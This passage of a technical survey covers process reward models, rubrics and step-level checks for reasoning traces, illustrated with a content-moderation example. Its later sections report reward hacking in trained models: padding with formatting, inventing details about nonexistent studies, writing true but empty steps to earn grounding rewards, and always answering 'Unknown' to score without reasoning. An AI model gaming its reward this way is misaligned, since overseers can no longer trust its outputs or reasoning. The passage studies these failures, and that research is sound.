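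One criterion, which is close to derivability, requires every claim that cites a passage to agree with that passage, keep the direction of the relationship it reports, and need no unstated inference. Another requires the model to explain why the evidence applies to the patient. In one example, a child has four skin patches caused by leprosy. The retrieved guidance reserves a three-drug treatment for patients with six or more patches, but an untrained model recommended it. The trained model compared the number of patches with the guidance and chose two drugs.

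The researchers worked with clinicians on 26 initial criteria and had a judge model apply them to 300 traces. They merged criteria that nearly always agreed, removed those that almost every trace passed or failed, and rewrote those that seldom applied. After three rounds, 15 criteria remained for a medical expert to review.

During training, a judge model applies only the criteria that suit the current step. A search step, for instance, gets a score for acquiring evidence but not for the final assessment. The algorithm then compares the step with others that followed similar evidence, and adds the result to the usual advantage for a correct answer:

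$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A_{i,k}^{\text{process}}$$

Here *i* is the trace, *k* is the step, and λ is 0.05. Meta's rubric, by contrast, gave one score to a whole trace.

With λ this small, the outcome advantage outweighs the process advantage whenever some traces reach the right verdict and others don't. Suppose trace B gets an outcome advantage of +1 and its false step B2 gets a process advantage of −2. The total for B2 is +0.9, so training still reinforces it. If every trace in the group reaches the right verdict, the outcome advantage is zero and B2 gets −0.1. The step scores therefore matter most when the verdict labels don't distinguish between the traces.

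Nevertheless, they made a substantial difference to the accuracy of small models. The table shows averages over seven medical benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None, with search | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Correct answers only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Correct answers and one process score per trace | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Correct answers and a process score per step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

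A single process score added almost nothing to the reward for correct answers, while scores for separate steps added 6.8 and 4.7 points. When a trace gets one score, an early search step can gain or lose credit for an assessment the model writes much later.

The traces also met more of the criteria, as expected when training rewards those criteria directly. For the larger model, the score for applying evidence rose from 23.3 to 41.4, which still leaves most of those criteria unmet. Some criteria reward a particular way of writing. To pass the check against premature conclusions, a trace must name a tempting but wrong answer and then correct it, so a trace that was right from the start would fail.

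This method doesn't require people to label individual steps, but it does require correct answers to the training questions, clinicians to develop and review the criteria, and a judge model that can apply them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to satisfy the criteria without eliminating unsupported claims.

### Writing a rubric from a model's mistakes

Experts are expensive, so Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, had a language model write the criteria. The model reads traces that reached wrong answers, usually alongside the right answers, and describes the mistakes. Each criterion has a short description of the error, a keyword and instructions for recognising it. To check a new trace, a judge selects the relevant keywords, looks for the errors listed under them, and marks the trace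 incorrect if it finds any.

For moderation, rollout 3 might produce the entry "overlooks the exception for quoted insults". Trace B would produce no entry, because its verdict is right. But if the man on the bus had posted the insult himself, the false claim in B2 would lead to the wrong verdict, "keep". The resulting entry could be "treats an insult aimed at 'people of your religion' as unrelated to religion". A judge could then use that entry to catch the same mistake in trace B, even though the verdict there is right.

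The researchers tested only whether the judge could predict which traces had wrong answers. By that standard, rejecting trace B would count as a false alarm. The table shows how Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with and without a rubric of 234 to 296 entries. Specificity is the share of wrong-answer traces that the model rejected, and balanced accuracy gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

| Subject | Specificity without rubric | Specificity with rubric | Balanced accuracy without | Balanced accuracy with |
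|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 12.2% | 63.4% | 56.1% | 67.7% |
| Mathematics | 16.1% | 61.3% | 53.8% | 58.6% |
| Chemical engineering | 77.7% | 82.5% | 67.9% | 71.2% |
| Philosophy and psychology | 22.5% | 34.3% | 57.1% | 56.7% |

In philosophy and psychology, the subjects most like moderation, the rubric made the judge stricter but not more accurate overall. Weir and colleagues suggest that the result was weak because two different subjects were combined and expert-labelled traces were lacking. Moderation labels have similar problems, since one policy can cover very different kinds of content and reviewers disagree about hard cases.

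The judge also struggled to apply the rubric. Even on the traces the entries came from, it rejected just 43% to 66% of those with wrong answers. Unfamiliar mistakes in new traces were therefore only part of the problem.

Using the rubric as a training reward in mathematics raised a small model's accuracy to 15.2%. Training with a judge that had no rubric gave 10.5%, and training by checking every answer gave 16.1%. Creating the rubric required 200 traces with known wrong answers, but the reward needed no answer labels after that. A moderation team would need verdict labels for a similar initial set. It would also have to add entries by hand when the policy changed, because past traces cannot contain mistakes about a new exception.

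### Labelling the reasons in video moderation

Many platforms already collect more than a verdict from reviewers, who often record which kind of violation they found or answer a series of questions before they decide. Researchers at two video platforms used these records to train models.

*BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked advertisements on the Chinese platform Kuaishou. Its model identifies a risk scenario, such as misleading marketing, then a specific violation, such as exaggerated income claims. The model first learned to imitate reasoning generated by a larger model. During reinforcement learning, it then earned half a point for the right scenario, another half if the violation type was also right, and one point for the correct format. A critic model, given the trace, the moderation guidelines and the true labels, added a score for the reasoning.

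The scenario and violation labels make it harder for a model to get full marks for the wrong reason. If a model removed a religious insult because of its swearing, the verdict would be right but the violation type would be wrong. The labels are less useful for trace B, because a post that breaks no rule has no violation type, so the critic would have to find B2. Since the critic sees the true label, it might judge a trace with the right verdict less strictly.

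Yang and colleagues report that their model was more accurate than the others they tested and that its reasoning was more consistent with the moderation principles, as judged by GPT-4o. The method needs labels for scenario and violation type, but not for each reasoning step.

*IPS* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the questions that TikTok's reviewers answer. To decide whether a video is unoriginal, for example, a reviewer might check for another account's watermark and for meaningful edits by the user. The researchers put such questions before the final question in the prompt and trained the model to predict the answer to each. In training, the final answer had a weight of 1 and each of the others 0.1. TikTok runs formal quality checks only on the final label, so the low weight limits the damage from errors in the other answers.

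They also replaced the reviewers' answers to the earlier questions with answers from a general-purpose model. The table gives F1 scores for detecting unoriginal videos.

| Training examples | Final label only | With answers from a model | With answers from reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 51.7 | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| 24,000 | 56.2 | 59.5 | 60.6 |
| 54,000 | 62.1 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| 90,000 | 65.7 | 66.8 | 66.3 |

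The model's answers were about as useful as the reviewers', although the two agreed only 67% to 79% of the time, and 57.6% on the final question. A general model may therefore answer narrow questions well enough for training even if it can't yet apply the whole policy. The choice of questions matters, though. In a test on sexual content, seven questions that rarely had the answer "yes" lowered F1 from 48.6 to 47.1, while two with more varied answers raised it to 53.0.

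In a 14-day trial on 10% of TikTok's traffic, the new model reduced views of inappropriate content by 0.22% compared with an older system. The two systems had different underlying models, so the extra questions may account for only part of the reduction.

The answers give human moderators something to inspect, but the final verdict needn't follow from them. The model produces all its answers in one pass and doesn't feed the earlier ones back into the prompt, so correcting one of them would not change the verdict. A developer could instead write a simple program that applies a rule to the recorded answers to determine the verdict. For the bus policy, the program would remove a post if it insults people for their religion, unless the author quotes and condemns the insult. If the model wrongly answered that the insult was not about religion, the program would still keep the post for the reason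 in trace B, and a reviewer would have to compare that answer with the post to find the mistake.

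## How process reward models perform outside mathematics

Reviewers don't have time to check every reason a model gives against the post being moderated. A process reward model (PRM) could do some of this checking by scoring each step of the model's reasoning against the post. But most PRMs are trained on mathematical solutions, and a moderation team needs one that can recognise when a step misdescribes the post.

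The cheapest option is to take a PRM trained on mathematics and use it unchanged, in the hope that sound reasoning looks much the same in every subject. Otherwise, a team has to collect reasoning traces from its own domain and have people or a judge model label the steps. Researchers have mostly used judge models to avoid paying experts.

### Mathematical PRMs in other subjects

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several mathematical PRMs and one of their own on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice question set that ContextPRM's developers also used. Its 14 subject areas are mathematics, physics, chemistry, engineering, computer science, biology, health, psychology, business, economics, law, history, philosophy and a mixed category. They took up to 150 questions from each area, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write the traces, and held a majority vote, weighting each trace's vote by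 its lowest step score.

The table shows the percentage-point gain over an ordinary majority vote with 16 traces per question. The Qwen PRM was trained on the human step labels in PRM800K, and the Math-Shepherd PRM was trained on labels derived from rollouts.

| Subject | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd PRM | Qwen PRM | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 | +6.5 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 | +7.5 |
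| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 | +4.6 |
| Psychology | 61.6% | −0.1 | +0.7 | +2.9 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 | +7.9 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 | +4.3 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 | +1.5 |
| All 14 subjects | 57.2% | +0.5 | +1.0 | +4.1 |

The mathematical PRMs helped in mathematics, physics and chemistry but made almost no difference in law, philosophy, history or psychology. Most of their gains there could be chance, because one percentage point is only about one and a half questions in a single subject. Human labels didn't help the Qwen PRM transfer, even though it was the stronger of the two in mathematics.

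VersaPRM did better in every subject. Its gain in law was 11 or 12 more correct answers out of 145. The paper's abstract compares this with a gain of 1.3 points for the Qwen PRM, but the detailed results list that figure for the Math-Shepherd PRM. ContextPRM's developers found a smaller benefit in their own test, which used more traces per question.

### How VersaPRM got its step labels

VersaPRM began as a Llama model trained on PRM800K. Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned it on traces for 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 traces per question, and 84,098 remained after the researchers removed those that were too long or had no readable answer. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, looked for the first step in each trace that was false, hard to verify, off topic or a dead end. The researchers used the steps before it as positive examples and the bad step as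 a negative one, and discarded everything after it.

They checked these labels by reading 30 traces the judge had accepted and 60 it had rejected. They agreed with 83% of the acceptances and 70% of the rejections, and estimate that about three quarters of all traces have correct labels. That is close to the roughly 80% they cite for PRM800K, although a sample of 90 traces leaves a wide margin of error.

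The judge that produced VersaPRM's labels was also given the correct answer to each question, which is a verdict label. As with BLM-Guard's critic, this may make the judge more lenient towards a trace like B. When the researchers withheld both the answer and the definitions of good and bad steps, their agreement with the judge on the accepted traces fell from 83% to 7%. Because they removed the two together, the test doesn't show which mattered more.

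The researchers also tested whether VersaPRM had merely become familiar with MMLU-Pro's format. They trained one PRM on the mathematical part of their data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The second did better in both mathematics and other subjects, so the variety of subjects itself helped. General knowledge also seems to matter, because a version built on a model specialised in mathematics did worse.

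In another experiment, a model rewrote one step of a sound trace to introduce an error, such as a misreading of the question. A moderation team could similarly change A2 to "The author is insulting the woman", and would already know which step was wrong. The experiment generated 73,829 of these steps. The extra data brought no significant overall improvement, though it helped somewhat in subjects far from mathematics.

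### Labels generated by a program

A program can label steps exactly if it has all the facts of a case. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) uses planning problems, such as moving stacked blocks into a required arrangement. A planning program tracks the position of every block, so it can grade any proposed move. An impossible move scores 0, a move that makes the goal unreachable scores 0.25, one that requires backtracking scores 0.5, a valid but inefficient one scores 0.75, and one on a best route to the goal scores 1.

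Pisano and Navigli generated about a million graded steps from nearly 15,000 problems and translated them into ordinary language. They report that adding this data to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd improved the resulting process reward models, especially on non-mathematical tests.

A moderation team could write a similar program for its policy. The program would generate a case, such as a post that quotes a religious insult without condemning it, then apply the rule and grade statements about the outcome. A PRM might learn from this how exceptions work, but it wouldn't learn to recognise condemnation in a real post, because the program sets that fact in advance instead of inferring it from text.

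### Outcome models do as well or better

VersaPRM's gains don't show that step labels are necessary, because Zeng and colleagues didn't train an outcome model on the same traces. Lee, Lee and colleagues made that comparison in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (October 2025), training four kinds of reward model on the VersaPRM data, each starting from the same 14-billion-parameter model.

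Two of the four reward models are *discriminative*: they read a trace and output numbers directly. The discriminative PRM uses its lowest step score as the score for the whole trace. The other two models are *generative*. They write out a check of the trace that ends with "Yes" or "No", and the score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over ten checks. The generative ORM was trained on checks whose conclusion matched the label for the final answer. The generative PRM was trained on checks that matched the step labels, and it stops at the first step it marks as wrong.

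In the table, each reward model picks one of 16 traces for every MMLU-Pro question. The last row shows the share of questions for which at least one of the 16 traces was correct, which is the highest accuracy any selection method could achieve.

| Selection method | Traces from Llama-3.1-8B | Traces from SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.2% | 48.4% |
| Discriminative ORM | 65.4% | 61.1% |
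| Discriminative PRM | 65.6% | 60.3% |
| Generative ORM | 70.0% | 65.3% |
| Generative PRM | 64.3% | 59.7% |
| At least one correct | 86.1% | 83.8% |

The generative ORM performed best, the two discriminative models were about equal, and the generative PRM performed worst. All four beat the majority vote by at least seven points, so the PRMs were still useful. In mathematics, where the step labels came from people, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as earlier studies had found.

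The researchers also tested the models, without further training, on medical and legal exam questions from other sources. The generative models did much better there than the discriminative ones. The generative ORM beat the generative PRM on traces from one model, and the two performed about equally well on traces from another.

This ranking is based on choosing correct answers, not on finding false reasons. Suppose the generative ORM checks trace B and writes that B2 is false because the man said "people of your religion". It should still end with "Yes", because "keep" is the right verdict and its training rewards agreement with the verdict. The generative PRM should stop at B2 and answer "No". In this ranking, trace B would count as a success for the ORM and a failure for the PRM.

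### Are long traces and noisy labels to blame?

Lee and colleagues give two explanations for the PRMs' weaker results, one of which is trace length. A PRM that scores a trace by its lowest-scoring step has more chances to reject a sound trace when there are more steps. If it wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, it rejects about 10% of sound traces with five steps and 33% of those with twenty.

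They support this with a theorem. Let Δ be the difference between the logarithm of the PRM's score for a trace and the logarithm of the true probability that the trace is correct. For a trace of *T* steps,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

Here σ² is the average variance of the PRM's error on a step. Errors more than *k* steps apart are uncorrelated, and ρ limits how far nearby errors can cancel. If σ² is 0.04, *k* is 1 and ρ is 0.005, the squared error is at least 0.15 for five steps and 0.60 for twenty. The typical score is then wrong by a factor of about 1.5 for the shorter trace and 2.2 for the longer one. An ORM's expected squared error has an upper limit that doesn't depend on trace length.

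The contrast is weaker than it looks. The limit for ORMs depends on the assumption that the variance of their error doesn't grow with the length of the trace, which may be false for long, complicated traces. The theorem also applies to the product of the step scores, whereas the main experiments used the lowest score.

The correlation between a subject's average trace length and the reward model's improvement over a majority vote was −0.61 for the generative PRM but only −0.06 for the discriminative one. The ORMs had positive correlations of 0.32 and 0.40, though with 14 subjects these could be due to chance.

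Lee and colleagues add that PRMs reject traces in which a model makes a mistake and then recovers. They tested this on the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the correct answer, about 15% of the benchmark. ORMs were much better at accepting these solutions. But this group also includes solutions in which the model never corrects its mistake, like trace B. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested mathematical PRMs, they counted finding the error in such solutions as a success. A moderation team that wants honest explanations should apply this standard to trace B, but could be more lenient with a trace that states B2 and later corrects it.

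The other explanation is label noise. Deliberately flipping some of the labels in PRM800K made the discriminative PRM much worse. The generative PRM was less affected, but it had a related problem on MMLU-Pro. A written check of a long trace rarely matches every step label, so filtering for matches removed many of the long traces. The filter kept only 28% of the checks for the generative PRM, compared with 51% for the generative ORM, and the generative PRM was trained on traces much shorter than those in the test.

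Attempts to fix these problems helped only slightly. Relabelling the steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash raised the discriminative PRM from 65.6% to 66.6%, slightly above the discriminative ORM. A more lenient filter kept 46% of the generative PRM's checks and reduced the length mismatch by about a third, but accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. The mismatch is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, unless most of the damage comes from the mismatch that remained.

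Based on these results, Lee and colleagues recommend a discriminative PRM when traces are short, labels are clean and speed matters, and a generative ORM when subjects are mixed. Moderation does not fully fit either description. Traces A and B have only three or four steps, which favours a PRM, but labels for steps like A3 are likely to be noisy.

### A contrary result from tool use

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, January 2025) found a clear advantage for PRMs when models use tools such as search engines and calculators. It predates the study by Lee and colleagues, and GRACE, a later benchmark, doesn't address their argument either. The researchers trained an ORM and a PRM from the same 8-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o to label and correct the training steps. Each then chose one of 30 attempts at each of 485 tasks whose answers people had checked. The PRM chose correctly 42.7%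 of the time and the ORM 23.9%. With attempts from a fine-tuned model, the PRM reached 60.3%, about 11 points ahead of the ORM.

The result depends heavily on how the step scores are combined into a score for the whole trace. The 60.3% came from using the highest step score. With the same PRM, the average gave 25.7%, the lowest score 23.7% and the product 23.1%, all far below the ORM. Nath and colleagues explain that the other methods penalise an early mistake even if the model recovers from it. The highest score also tended to come from a late step, so the PRM may have been measuring mainly whether the attempt ended well.

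Rating a trace by its highest step score would be a poor choice for moderation. In the first example, traces A and B both have a highest score of 0.95, but their lowest scores differ. A team should therefore choose a method by how well it finds false steps, because the method that is best at picking correct answers may miss them.

The PRM scored 60.3% when it could see what each tool had returned and 55.4% when it couldn't. This finding applies more easily to moderation, where a PRM needs to see the post for the same reason.

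### Training a PRM to check grounding

VersaPRM's labels mark whether a step is correct in general. The GRACE benchmark from Pham and colleagues is closer to moderation, because its labels mark whether the supplied text supports each step. Its traces answer either logic questions from exams or questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages. Ten models wrote about 160,000 traces, and three judge models, one Gemma and two Qwen, labelled every step.

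The training set contains 29,612 steps, each with a label that at least two of the judges agreed on. People labelled only the test set, which contains 2,044 steps from traces on which the judges had disagreed. Two annotators marked each step independently, and another person settled their disagreements. The annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

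The labels also record the type of error. B2 would count as a contradiction of the source, and rollout 3, which overlooks the exception, would be a rule violation. The judges did better when their instructions listed these types. Gemma-4-31B's F1 for finding ungrounded steps rose from 68.8 to 77.5 with the list. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 81.5. Fine-tuning on the training set raised Qwen3-8B's score from 49.6 to 71.2, so a team could run a fairly capable checker at low cost. The models would probably score higher on ordinary traces, since Pham and colleagues chose the test traces for their difficulty.

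They then used a PRM trained on these labels in reinforcement learning. One version of the reward measured the answer's word overlap with the correct answer (F1), with a penalty for bad formatting. The other added the share of steps that the PRM classified as grounded. Two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, scored the grounding of the results.

| Model | Reward | F1, logic questions | F1, passage questions | Grounding (Qwen) | Grounding (Gemma) |
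|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Before training | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B | Answer only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B | Answer and PRM | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B | Before training | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B | Answer only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B | Answer and PRM | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 8B | Before training | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B | Answer only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
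| 8B | Answer and PRM | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

With the answer reward alone, the smallest model's answers improved while its grounding score fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding the PRM raised grounding to 74.6 and improved the answers further. The 8-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern with smaller changes. The 4-billion-parameter model's grounding didn't fall under the answer reward, so accuracy and grounding don't always conflict. Adding the PRM raised that model's grounding by only about a point.

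The scorers weren't independent of the PRM. One of them, Qwen3.5-27B, had helped label the PRM's training data, and the other came from the same model family as another labeller. The trained models may therefore have learned to produce traces that these scorers in particular rate highly. Human labels for a sample of traces from before and after training would show how much of the improvement is real.

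GRACE's PRM evaluates every step, but this reward, like Meta's rubric, gives the whole trace a single number. If the PRM correctly marks one ungrounded step in trace B and one in each of the two rollouts that end in "remove", the four rewards are 2, 1.67, 0.5 and 0.75. The GRPO advantages are then about +1.24, +0.70, −1.17 and −0.77. Training still reinforces B2, though less than A4. FaithMed's training, by contrast, scored each step separately.

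### What each check costs and misses

A PRM requires most of its effort before it is used, while many alternatives require theirs for every trace they score. Suppose a developer scores an eight-step trace with 16 rollouts per step, which takes 8 × 16 = 128 continuations. If a full trace always has eight steps, a continuation from step 1 adds seven steps, one from step 2 adds six, and so on, for a total of 16 × 28 = 448 new steps, equivalent to 56 complete traces. A discriminative PRM scores all eight steps in a single pass without generating any text.

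Preparing a PRM takes a lot of compute, but using a judge model to label the steps reduces it. VersaPRM's training data has 487,380 labelled steps. Labelling them from 16 continuations per step would have taken about 7.8 million continuations, whereas the judge model processed each of the 84,098 traces once.

Generative reward models are slower than discriminative ones. Lee and colleagues measured about 0.0005 seconds per trace for their discriminative models, 0.031 for the generative PRM and 0.057 for the generative ORM. At those speeds, a million traces would take about 8 minutes, 8.5 hours and 16 hours, respectively.

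The table compares a discriminative PRM with the other checks on one eight-step trace. The sample sizes are examples, and a team could choose smaller ones.

| Check | What it estimates | Labels needed | Access to the moderation model | Cost per trace | Typical error missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM | Whether each step is correct or grounded | Step labels for training, from people or a judge model | The trace only | One scoring pass | A mistake that the labellers also made |
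| Rollouts | The chance of the right verdict after each step | A verdict label for each post | Continuing a partial trace | 128 continuations | A false step that leads to the right verdict |
| Entropy of the verdict | How settled the verdict is after the trace | None | Verdict probabilities | One pass | A confident mistake |
| Agreement between samples | How often new traces reach the same verdict | None | Repeated sampling | 16 new traces | A mistake that the samples share |
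| Coherence of neighbouring steps | Whether each step fits the one before | None with a general judge, step labels for a trained checker | The trace only | Seven comparisons | A coherent trace that misdescribes the post |
| Deleting steps | Whether the verdict depends on each step | None | Editing the trace and asking for a new verdict | Eight short runs | A false step on which the verdict depends |
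| Audit against the rules | Whether the rules support the verdict | None, but the rules must be written down | The verdict, and the trace if the audit covers it | One written audit | A false reason for a verdict that the rules support |

"None" refers only to running a check, and a team would still need some labelled examples to test whether the check works on its posts. The implicit and unsupervised PRMs described earlier take about as little computation to run as an ordinary PRM and don't need human step labels, but the weaknesses of the verdict labels or language model used to train them also affect their scores.

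### What a fair test on moderation would need

None of these studies compares a PRM with the other checks on the same moderation traces. Meta tested a rubric, Reddit audited verdicts and Mei and colleagues measured entropy on memes, but they used different posts and standards. VersaPRM, GRACE and the comparison by Lee and colleagues don't include moderation. Any claim that one of these methods works best for moderation is therefore an extrapolation.

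A fair test would give every check the same traces, written by the same model about the same posts under one version of the policy. Any judge or PRM should start from the same base model and see the same information, since a judge that knows the right verdict has an advantage over one that doesn't. The test would also need to set the same label and compute budget for every check, and use separate data to choose thresholds and ways of combining step scores. ToolComp shows how much the way of combining step scores can matter.

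People would have to label the steps of the test traces, even for checks that run without step labels. They should record separately whether a step is grounded and whether the rules permit it, because one check may detect only ungrounded steps and another only steps the rules don't permit. Where careful reviewers disagree about a step like A3, the test should keep both answers instead of a single label.

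The main measure should be how often a check finds the faulty step without rejecting sound ones. The test also needs many traces that reach the right verdict through a false step. About 200 would be barely enough to distinguish a check that finds 60% of the errors from one that finds 50%. If one trace in twenty has this flaw, annotators would have to read about 4,000 randomly chosen traces to find 200.

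Step labels can't show whether a verdict depended on the reasoning trace, so causal checks need a different standard. Researchers could build two systems for this purpose. In the first, the model call that produces the verdict never receives the trace. In the second, the final call receives the trace and the policy but not the post. Editing the trace can change the verdict only in the second system, so a good causal check should distinguish the two even when their traces are identical.

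## What happens when a check becomes a training reward

A test like this would measure how well each check finds faulty steps in traces from a model that was not trained with that check. A team would probably then want to use the best check as a training reward. Once it does, the model learns from the check's mistakes as well as its correct judgments, so the accuracy measured in the test may no longer apply.

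### Measuring, selecting and training

A developer can use a check to measure a model by scoring its traces without changing the model. The developer can also use it for selection, by sampling several traces for a post and keeping the one with the highest score. In training, the developer uses the score as a reward, which makes the model more likely to write traces like the high-scoring ones.

Suppose one trace in 1,000 puts the phrase "as the post makes clear" before a false claim, and the checker always gives such traces its top score. If the developer uses the checker only to measure traces, this flaw affects 0.1% of them. Selecting the best of 16 traces raises the figure to about 1.6%, and selecting the best of 256 raises it to about 23%. Selecting the best of *n* traces can make a kind of trace at most *n* times as common. Training has no such limit, because the model earns a high reward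 whenever it writes the phrase, so the phrase could end up in nearly every trace.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used the same kinds of reward model for selection and for training. Their models were small chat models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the reward models scored whole responses instead of steps. Two larger reward models provided a "gold" score that stood for true quality. The researchers measured how much of the gain in reward was not real:

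$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in reward}}$$

If the reward rises by 1 and the gold score by 0.6, the index is 0.4. The index was between 0.41 and 0.66 at the end of reinforcement learning, depending on the model and the reward model. In one run it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, so an early test would have made the reward model look much more reliable than it later was. The gold score stopped improving but did not collapse.

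Training also produced behaviours that selection did not. When a Qwen model was trained with a Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the unearned reward by the end, while selection showed no such effect. The researchers then asked the models about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. Models trained with the Qwen reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Models trained with a Llama reward model did so in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and the Llama one to advice on how to look things up.

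Better checkers reduce the problem. When the researchers selected the best of 64 responses, the average index was 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000. The earlier PROF results also suggest that using a checker for selection is safer than using its scores as a reward, because the PRM helped when it only selected training traces and did harm when its scores became part of the reward.

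### True steps that add nothing

A model can earn a reward for grounded steps by writing steps that are true but useless. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, when they trained small models to answer questions about a supplied text. A hallucination detector compared each sentence of the trace with the text. If the answer was wrong, the whole trace got −1. If the answer was right, each supported sentence got +1 and each unsupported sentence got −1. In trace B, the false step B2 would get −1 even though the verdict is right.

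Under this reward, the models began to write correct sentences that contributed nothing to the reasoning. The researchers responded with an *information-gain penalty*. For each sentence, an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings, finds the most similar earlier sentence. If the similarity is above 0.9 and the new sentence is supported, it counts as redundant. Its reward is then

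$$R = \max(0,\; 1 - 0.2L)$$

where *L* counts how many times the trace has returned to that earlier sentence. The first repetition earns 0.8, the second 0.6, and the fifth and any later ones earn nothing. A separate penalty applies when the trace repeats too many of the same word sequences.

Despite its name, the penalty measures similarity, not information about the verdict. If the reasoning said "The post mentions a bus" and then "A bus appears in the post", the penalty would reduce the reward for the second sentence, but the first would keep its full +1 even though it is decorative. The information gain described earlier would give the first sentence almost no reward, but it couldn't simply replace the similarity test, because it also rewards B2.

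The method also uses *resampling*. When the detector finds an unsupported sentence, the model goes back to the text before it and writes a new continuation. For trace B, it would keep B1 and rewrite the rest. The original and new traces share their opening, so the difference between their rewards applies to the text after it. The table shows the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over five question sets.

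| Version | Answers supported by the text | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| GRPO with an answer reward | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| Full method | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Without the information-gain penalty | 77.9% | 61.1 |
| Without the repetition penalty | 74.1% | 54.7 |
| Without resampling | 67.2% | 54.3 |

The information-gain penalty made the smallest difference of the three components. These figures measure answers, so they don't show how many empty steps the penalty prevented. Ordinary GRPO is a weak baseline here because it lowered this model's F1.

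A judge model not used in training rated 21.0% of the sentences in traces that led to correct answers as unsupported before training, and 7.5% afterwards. When training rewarded only the answer, the answers became better supported but the traces became worse.

Nie and colleagues also tested whether false steps matter when the answer is right. They had GPT-5.2 turn such steps into new questions, and two small models gave unsupported answers to 59% and 49% of these questions. These rates are probably high because the researchers chose the hardest of five candidates for each question. Still, the experiment supports the earlier worry that the mistake in trace B could cause wrong verdicts on other posts. On a set of these questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave supported answers 52.9% of the time after training on answers alone and 65.5% after training with step rewards.

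### Scaling the credit for each step

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, take a different approach, although Nie and colleagues gave their own method the same name. Gui's team doesn't add a reward for each step. It computes the usual advantage *A* from the answer, then multiplies it by a factor *M* for each step:

$$M = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)V + \alpha & \text{if } A > 0 \\ (1-\alpha)(1-V) + \alpha & \text{if } A \le 0 \end{cases}$$

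*V* is 1 if the required evidence supports the step and 0 if it doesn't. The best results came with α at 0, where only supported steps get credit in good traces and only unsupported steps get blame in bad ones.

In the first bus example, traces A and B had advantages of +1, and the two rollouts that ended in "remove" had −1. With α at 0, every step of trace A keeps its +1, but B2 gets 0. The first three steps of rollout 4 also get 0, so training no longer penalises them, while the rollout's mistaken conclusion still gets −1. This corrects both problems that the verdict reward caused here, although training only stops reinforcing B2 and doesn't discourage it.

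The method needs evidence labels, because each training question comes with the minimal set of documents required to answer it. A moderation team would have to mark which words in each post and which policy clauses decide the case. The verifier must also check whether a step describes the evidence accurately. B2 refers to the right words in the post but misdescribes them, so a verifier that only checked which evidence a step used would pass it.

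Gui and colleagues combine this scaling with an answer reward that allows the model to refuse. The reward for a right answer is the model's initial error rate, the penalty for a wrong one is its initial success rate, and an unnecessary refusal gets 0. If the model initially gets 54.1% of questions right and 32.8% wrong, a right answer gets +0.328 and a wrong one gets −0.541. Answering then has a positive expected reward only if the model has at least a 62% chance of being right. In moderation, refusing could mean sending the post to a person.

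For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training. The reward used the same criterion, so this mainly confirms that training worked as designed. Compared with ordinary GRPO, step scaling alone lowered the model's share of correct answers from 82.8% to 77.8%. The full method, with both components, kept correct answers close to the GRPO level, at 82.4%, and reduced wrong answers from 14.4% to 7.3%, replacing many of them with refusals.

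### Adding a sound trace to the group

A team can also keep rewarding the answer and supply good reasoning as an example. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, built puzzles in which the model must work out a price from a chain of comparisons. Half of the puzzles lack a necessary fact, so their right answer is "Unknown". After ordinary GRPO, all three models they tested answered "Unknown" every time, which scores 50% without any reasoning.

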